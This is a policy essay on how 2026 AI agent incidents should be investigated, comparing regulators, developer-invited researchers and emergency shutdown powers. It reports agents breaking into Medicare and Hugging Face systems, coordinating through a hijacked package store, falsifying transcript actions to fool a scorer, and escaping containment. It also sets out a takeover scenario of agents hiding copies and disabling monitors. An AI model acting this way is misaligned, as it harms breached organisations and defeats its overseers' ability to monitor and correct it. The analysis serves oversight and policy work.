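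However, the evidence an enforcement agency collects may be of little use to anyone else. The agency usually keeps it confidential unless it brings a case, so a rival developer whose system has the same fault could wait years to hear of it. An NTSB docket, by contrast, lets other airlines learn from a crash while the inquiry is still going on.

Prejudgement is also a problem. In September, before the document demands went out, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that reviews of the logs had shown the AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own. He may be right, but his conclusion about the cause is disputed, and he leads the agency that will decide whether to sue.

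California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over its agents' attacks. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena does not mean investigators have found a violation. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it. If a judge granted the request, it would impose a restriction that no federal agency has tried to impose in these cases.

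### The Medicare portal in Australia

The Australian case has the best public record of who knew what and when. The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
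| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive testifies to a parliamentary committee |
| 23 November | The government releases its correspondence about the breach |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records.

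After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed old test and training runs and discovered the breach. It waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia, and then wrote to an address for security tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Ortega's 24-hour rule, extended to internal testing, would have removed most of the four-week wait but would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

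Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary committee, as he had in Washington, but OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon apologized and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, but had since learned that it was better to warn people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Unlike Hawley's subcommittee, the committee obtained a senior executive's explanation on the record.

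The nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages from the government's files became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested them. They show slow handling in Canberra as well as at OpenAI. The transcripts of the agent's run do not appear to have become public, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI to know what the agent did.

The government has set up a task force and has been considering whether the breach broke Australian law. It is also considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would support, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The committee does not appear to have published findings on the breach. OpenAI has already changed its practice. Kwon testified that the company now monitors models in real time during training and had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response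 to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### Punishment and disclosure

Opponents say that companies expecting punishment will disclose less, and later. The Medicare case supports their argument, because the government learned of the breach only from OpenAI, the company that had caused it. OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of past runs. If every breach it found could have led to a criminal charge, its lawyers might have advised against searching.

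The Hawley–Murphy bill would worsen that problem. A developer's liability would depend partly on whether it knew that its agent could hack, and an internal incident log is good evidence that it knew. The bill's phrase "had reason to know" offers some protection against companies that avoid looking, but a prosecutor would find it harder to disprove a claim of ignorance without a written record. The White House has created a similar problem. A task force that Ferguson co-chairs has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, so a company that complies may be giving evidence to the head of the agency investigating it.

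Yet fear of punishment does not explain the 2026 delays very well. No American or Australian official had begun proceedings over the Medicare breach during the four weeks that OpenAI withheld news of it. Kwon attributed the delay to a wish for more facts and a habit of treating the matter as technical. He had reasons not to mention legal risk, so his explanation deserves some caution. Still, OpenAI reported the New South Wales breach much faster, when it was under more scrutiny. One quick report proves little, especially as new monitoring had also made the breach easier to spot, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure always makes companies stay silent.

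An order to make changes also gives companies less reason to hide an incident than the threat of punishment does. Under Ortega's plan, the developer that reports an incident has to make the same improvements as its competitors, so it gains little by hiding it. A fine or prison sentence, however, would fall on the developer that reported it.

Defenders of liability reply that a safety inquiry and a legal one can run side by side under separate rules of evidence. American law already does this for plane crashes by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of civil suits. An AI version could give both inquiries the transcripts and server logs, which a company creates whether or not anyone investigates. The safety investigators could withhold their interviews with engineers from the legal inquiry, and courts could refuse to admit the investigators' conclusions. The FTC or a prosecutor would question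 witnesses separately, with the witnesses' lawyers present. Companies would face penalties for late notice or destroyed logs in either inquiry.

Such rules would reduce the conflict without removing it. A prosecutor could still use a published safety report to work out which engineers to question and which logs to demand, even if the report itself were inadmissible in court. The separation would also have to bind every authority with jurisdiction over the case. Congress could restrict what the FTC and American courts do with an engineer's interview, but not what Australian investigators do with it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and an engineer who speaks freely to an American board might still have to worry about proceedings in several other countries.

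## The case for outside researchers invited in by the developer

A developer can get an outside account of an incident without giving evidence to a prosecutor. It can invite independent researchers to read the transcripts and publish what they find. These researchers cannot fine anyone, order changes or demand documents, and they can start without a new law.

### What an invitation makes possible

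The main attraction of inviting in outside researchers is speed. OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. On 29 July it reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three researchers began work in OpenAI's offices that evening and published their report four weeks later. Senator Markey introduced his bill for a national investigation board in September, after they had finished.

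Investigating incidents also takes unusual skills. A single agent's transcript can be as long as dozens of novels, and much of it makes little sense out of context. METR had experience with such material from a study it published in May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from a test environment or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A new government board would probably have to recruit from the same small group of people who have these skills.

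A company may also show invited researchers material that it would fight to keep from a regulator. OpenAI let the three read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, which it treats as intellectual property. But this arrangement offers less legal protection than it appears to, because no law keeps a private nonprofit's conclusions out of civil suits, as one does for the NTSB's, and the FTC's investigation of AI companies already extends to METR.

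### METR's framework

METR published a framework for these investigations on 28 July 2026, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. METR recommends that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply. Independent researchers would lead these deeper investigations or at least review them in depth.

An investigation should establish what the agents did. Researchers would ask which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards on, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

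METR also wants investigators to look for the cause in the models' training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If cheating earned high scores, training may have strengthened it. The investigators would therefore try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Cutting agents off from the internet, for example, could prevent another break-in without removing a tendency to cheat.

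Answering these questions requires much more access than logs alone. Under the framework, The Decoder reports, researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They need complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, as well as interviews with staff. They should also be able to run automated searches over the training data to see how often similar incidents happened during training. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests ablation tests, which involve removing part of the training data and studying how the resulting model differs. Such a test could show that a particular set of exercises produced the behaviour, which a transcript can only suggest.

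METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The NTSB keeps investigating after its preliminary report, but a developer that invites researchers in for a narrower investigation has no duty to invite them back for a full one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a collection of exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a known flaw in a target program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' transcripts and messages.

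About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called the "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test.

OpenAI had already seen signs of trouble. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the internal store they fetched software packages from, and they were using it to leave each other messages. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. On 7 July it approved a restart and began launching tens of thousands of agents.

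OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same software store. Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the store. It was probably right. In an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym targets, the intended flaw does not allow anyone to reach the flag. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the store, which had become a message board.

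The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a scorer that OpenAI was not running. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

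The agents searched for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face, where records of similar tests were hosted. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to read files on one of the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and by the next morning they had reached private database records and code.

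A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators never learned why, but they suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own analysis, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI later said the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

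### Three visits to OpenAI

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, to work with them. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI approves the restart of its experiments |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
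| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 29–31 July | First visit by the outside researchers |
| 5–6 August | Second visit |
| 15–16 August | Third visit |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 26 August | The researchers and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |

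At the start of the first visit, the researchers had about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the message board late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material.

OpenAI invited the researchers back. On the second visit they tested how complete the transcripts were by taking a random sample of messages and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three. They reported this as a limitation in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the researchers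 could check.

The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. On the third visit, the researchers repeated their test with 100 messages and linked 99 of them to agents in the collection. They estimated that the collection captured a little over 90 percent of what agents had done on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

The researchers had no power to demand the missing transcripts, but they could tell OpenAI that the published report would describe the evidence as incomplete. This seems to have worked, though OpenAI had chosen to cooperate and was about to publish its own account. When the researchers first proposed a broader set of data, on 3 August, OpenAI preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long.

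### What the researchers found

The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. By then they could already calculate the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. A company that thinks its agents were after answers might try to prevent a repeat by guarding the answers better, which would have done little to stop these agents.

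About 1,200 agents used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. The agent that had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face did veto a plan to email a dataset's owner, on the grounds that it would be social engineering, meaning an attempt to trick a person into helping.

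No agent tried to warn a human. The researchers searched every transcript for signs that an agent had considered doing so and found between three and six cases. In some of them, the agent reasoned that reporting the problem was not its task, or that it had no way to reach anyone.

Agents had falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. An agent would appear to run one command while running another, or would alter the output recorded in the transcript. Every example the researchers found was a small test, and the aim stated in the agents' reasoning was to fool the automated scorer. The researchers rarely saw reasoning about hiding from people, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and could not rule out mistakes or deception in its work.

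The outside researchers discovered the falsified actions only because of the third visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would not have mentioned altered records. Such omissions are a serious drawback of quick reports, even accurate ones.

### Decisions made before the report

By the time the public could read these findings, people had already made several important decisions. Hugging Face had shut the agents out and called the FBI. OpenAI had paused part of its training, and had deactivated and encrypted the research model so that even its own researchers could not run it. House members had asked for OpenAI's internal logs.

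OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run two days after the report's publication. It had been reading drafts since 1 August and had received the version that described the falsified actions on 19 August, so it had time to take the findings into account. Everyone else had two days to read more than 70 pages before the restart. They could not have learned from the report whether the restart was safe, because OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were outside the investigation's scope.

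### The terms OpenAI set

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resemble questions in METR's framework and cover the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

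The answer to that question was yes, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat and the exercises drew them towards the software store. The evidence for this is good, but the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's training had produced agents that behave this way. Readers therefore learn much more about how a flawed test contributed to the attack than about how OpenAI's training choices did. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other, but the investigators could not pursue this.

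The agreement also excluded earlier incidents. OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they had continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. Anyone judging whether the attack was isolated or part of a pattern needs to know about both.

| What METR's framework asks for | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
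|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
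| A judgment on the planned remedies | None, because remedies were out of scope |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, and they had to paraphrase others. The company also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

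The investigators kept the right to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. Outsiders have to trust them on that, but this right is a stronger safeguard than METR had in 2025, when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for a set of openly available models. METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to send that review to OpenAI for approval.

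METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used OpenAI's models for free to analyse the transcripts. It valued that use at about $400,000, which is a lot for six days' work but small compared with the commitments of around $71 million it raised in six months, according to its *Updates* page. METR could probably manage without OpenAI's credits, but it could not have read the transcripts without OpenAI's permission.

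### The dispute over independence

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. They wrote that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction.

Critics argue that nobody should call such a report independent. OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, edited the text and decided whether the investigators could return. It could refuse to invite them again if it disliked what they wrote, and still tell the public that outsiders had examined the incident. Some of these critics praise the researchers' work but fault the company. Critics also object that three people were too few for an incident of this size, and that using an OpenAI model to read the transcripts would be reckless if the models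 were conspiring. Some want Congress to require outside investigations once an incident passes a set level of severity.

The investigators say they stand by their claims and conclusions despite these pressures. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and point out that the company shared additional data several times at their request. They also wanted to avoid punishing openness, since a developer that suffers for inviting researchers in may not do so again. The alternative to their report in August 2026 was OpenAI's own account of the agents' behaviour, with no outside check.

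That is a good defence of accepting the invitation, but it does not answer the objection about judgment calls. A reader cannot tell which passages the investigators softened, or whether they would have pressed harder for evidence about the earlier incidents if they had had a legal right to it. NTSB investigators also depend on Boeing's cooperation, but Boeing cannot exclude them from the next crash investigation.

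Later events fit both sides of the argument. METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and published the results in October. They had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had evidently not shut them out over their embarrassing August report. A critic could answer that they kept their access because that report had stayed within limits the company could accept.

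METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value of access and the drawback of needing the company's permission to publish. From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Invited researchers can therefore contradict their host in public. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

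Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. His second reason is serious, and a government board would face the same concern. It would be easier to accept if someone other than Anthropic had decided which details were dangerous.

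The rules also vary between engagements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication altogether for a smaller review in October. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. A public agency would not have to negotiate its right to publish each time.

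### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own Claude models had broken into outside systems in three separate incidents during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the case that worries the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third, an internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped after identifying them as real.

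On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Preparing for that review had already led Anthropic to a fourth incident. It had found the other three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a group of runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. In one of the missed runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

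Anthropic had strong reasons to search carefully before its July announcement, yet it found the fourth incident only when it had to assemble the records for someone else, before METR had begun to investigate. This is some of the clearest evidence in favour of inviting outsiders.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 9 September. The terms were wider than OpenAI's. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

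Anthropic published its own assessment at the same time and withdrew part of what it had said in July. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It did not find a definitive root cause in their training. METR therefore had a detailed account to check, including the question of root cause, which Anthropic's own researchers could not answer.

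Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November. The METR report that appeared the next day was about the speed of Anthropic's research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December. They were not in its list of publications in late November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the Hugging Face report. Neither organisation appears to have announced an extension or a publication date.

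## The case for acting before the investigation is finished

OpenAI released two new flagship models in the four months after Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, and METR had still not reported its findings. People who want to act first think AI changes so quickly that findings will usually arrive after the decisions they were meant to inform. They would restrict a dangerous system at once and investigate while the restriction is in force.

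### How far models advance during an inquiry

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best models can handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a 12-month inquiry, and 64 times as long by the end of a 24-month inquiry, the upper end of the NTSB's target. The report by Wijk and colleagues came out 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In that time the horizon would grow to only about 1.3 times its starting length.

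In mid-2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, both put the doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can complete at roughly four months. The institute used a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR's estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) depend on the starting date. Task length doubled every 89 days in the data since 2024, but about every 196 days in the full series since 2019.

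| Doubling time | Growth in 44 days | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.4 times | 17 times |
| Four months | 1.3 times | 8 times |
| 196 days | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |

An inquiry that takes a year falls well behind on any of these estimates, unlike one that takes six weeks. But nobody can be sure the leading models are still following the trend. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026.

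The leading model also changes often. The public was using GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. The lead moves between companies too. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 7 September, and Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both by the end of the month.

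However, a finding can remain useful even after a newer model can do longer tasks. After the July attack, OpenAI took the hardest exercises from ExploitGym and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and that Astra never did. The findings about Sol's behaviour were therefore a poor guide to Astra's within weeks. But OpenAI could build the test only because people had worked out what happened in July, and it can give the same test to later models.

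### Many copies, lasting harm and no second warning

A faulty model can do damage in many places at once, because a company may run thousands of copies of it. Aircraft of one type also share design faults, and regulators sometimes ground them all before anyone knows the cause of an accident. Unlike aircraft, AI agents can pass on what they learn to each other, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board in July.

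Some harm is also permanent. A company can replace stolen passwords but cannot recover private records that someone has copied. It would be worse if an agent copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a computer outside the developer's control. The stolen copy would keep running even if the developer switched off its own copies.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a personal essay in late August that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. In those earlier cases, single agents had edited a test or opened an answer file. She thought that within about six months the leading agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company.

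From there, in her account, the agents could disable the monitoring meant to find them and recruit each new model the company trained. As the company handed more of its work to agents, the hidden group would come to control both the company and the development of its later models. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. If her timing is right, a twelve-month inquiry that opened in late August 2026 would end half a year after such a takeover could have begun.

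Cotra also doubts that the next incident will be as easy to see. Agents trying to deceive investigators, and not just an automated scorer, might leave far fewer traces, and a company might cover up what it found.

She had read the transcripts, but her forecast is a judgment rather than a measurement, and its six months had not run out by December. The evidence on warnings is mixed. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no sign of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) as severe as its incidents later revealed. In September, however, one of OpenAI's monitoring models caught another model contacting a chatbot outside the company, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, which relies on OpenAI's own description.

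### A legal power to shut models down

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the government to be able to order a shutdown without waiting for an investigation. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack.

Lieu's best argument comes from the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models in June. The Commerce Department had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak, and on 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that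 officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He wants Congress to settle the procedure before the next emergency, as it has for food and car recalls.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off some or all users, or shut it down entirely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

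The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action after determining that such an incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its activity records, which would also help investigators. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

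The bill would do less for early action than its name suggests. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident, and the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Tom's Hardware points out, a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would probably not qualify, because the agents were taking a test. An order would also have no expiry date, and the Secretary would not have to review it when investigators reported their findings.

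Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026. On 4 December it was still a proposal, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement in Congress on what a final law should contain. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to go much further and halt all frontier AI development, which its director says would give Congress time to write good laws.

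### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 before anyone had established why their models had misbehaved.

| Company and work stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July; varied by project | New security controls for each project |
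| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards |
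| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, over by 31 August | New rules for the testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning exercises | Several weeks; most back by 31 August | Software that detects and blocks escape attempts |

Neither company stopped all its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work during the August pause. That month OpenAI also held back some work on Astra, which had played no part in the attack, because the model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks by itself.

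The conditions for resuming mostly concerned containment and monitoring. For its largest run, OpenAI also promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Neither company made a restart depend on finding the cause. Anthropic had resumed most of its training by 31 August, while its study of the causes was still under way and before METR had begun its own. Resuming before the cause is known can be reasonable, because a company can seal a test environment without knowing why its agents tried to leave it. Anthropic's new rules for testers include sensible precautions of that kind, such as checking beforehand that every exercise has a solution.

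The September pause shows the limits of those repairs. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another of its research models got out of a restricted training environment. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

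OpenAI used its 11-day training pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found routes to the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and cut its models off from the internet before training resumed on 1 October. By November it also had a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, frontier research models cannot run until it is restored.

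OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier, so the public had no chance to question the decision beforehand. METR and Redwood, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The companies have continued to delay particular projects. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety requirements, and Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of training to improve security, but neither announced a general halt.

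### What can go wrong with early action

OpenAI's brief pause in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, failed. Replacing the software store erased the agents' old messages, which were evidence, but did not change the agents' reasons for sending them. The agents had a new message board running a day after the restart.

People who act early may also be wrong about the cause. Lieu wrote on 14 August that the model had broken into Hugging Face to get the answer key to its test. The outside investigators' report contradicted that explanation twelve days later. The mistake does little harm to Lieu's bill, because switching off a model works regardless of what its agents were trying to do, but it could have misdirected a narrower measure.

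A narrow restriction causes little disruption, but anyone who acts early has to guess the cause correctly for it to work. A broad restriction doesn't depend on that guess, but it also stops a great deal of harmless work. Anthropic's customers faced a broad one in June, when a restriction on foreign nationals made two models unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, doubted that restricting the more powerful model was necessary yet. He saw a huge difference between understanding a software flaw and carrying out an attack. The following month, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack, though without the safeguards of a public model.

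Caution also costs developers money and slows their research. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. These costs are significant, but a company of OpenAI's size can afford them. It may worry more about losing ground to competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 because it objected to one developer pausing while others continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

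Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, applies the same reasoning to countries. "A pause is not a safeguard," he said in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), and warned that if the United States slows down while others speed up, it will end up with someone else's AI. Lawler was criticizing state moratoriums on AI infrastructure, which differ from stopping a training run after an accident. He is right that a pause fixes nothing unless someone uses the time, as OpenAI did in September. His bill would set national standards for finding and controlling the AI agents on an organisation's network.

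### Temporary restrictions that depend on findings

A compromise would be to impose a restriction at once but give it an early expiry date. Whoever imposed it could renew it only after investigators reported what they had established, what they still did not know and whether the danger continued. The restriction would have to be reversible and cover as little as possible. Pausing a training run is usually reversible, because the developer can save the model and continue later. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after one of its models showed signs of cheating, and resumed from a saved copy.

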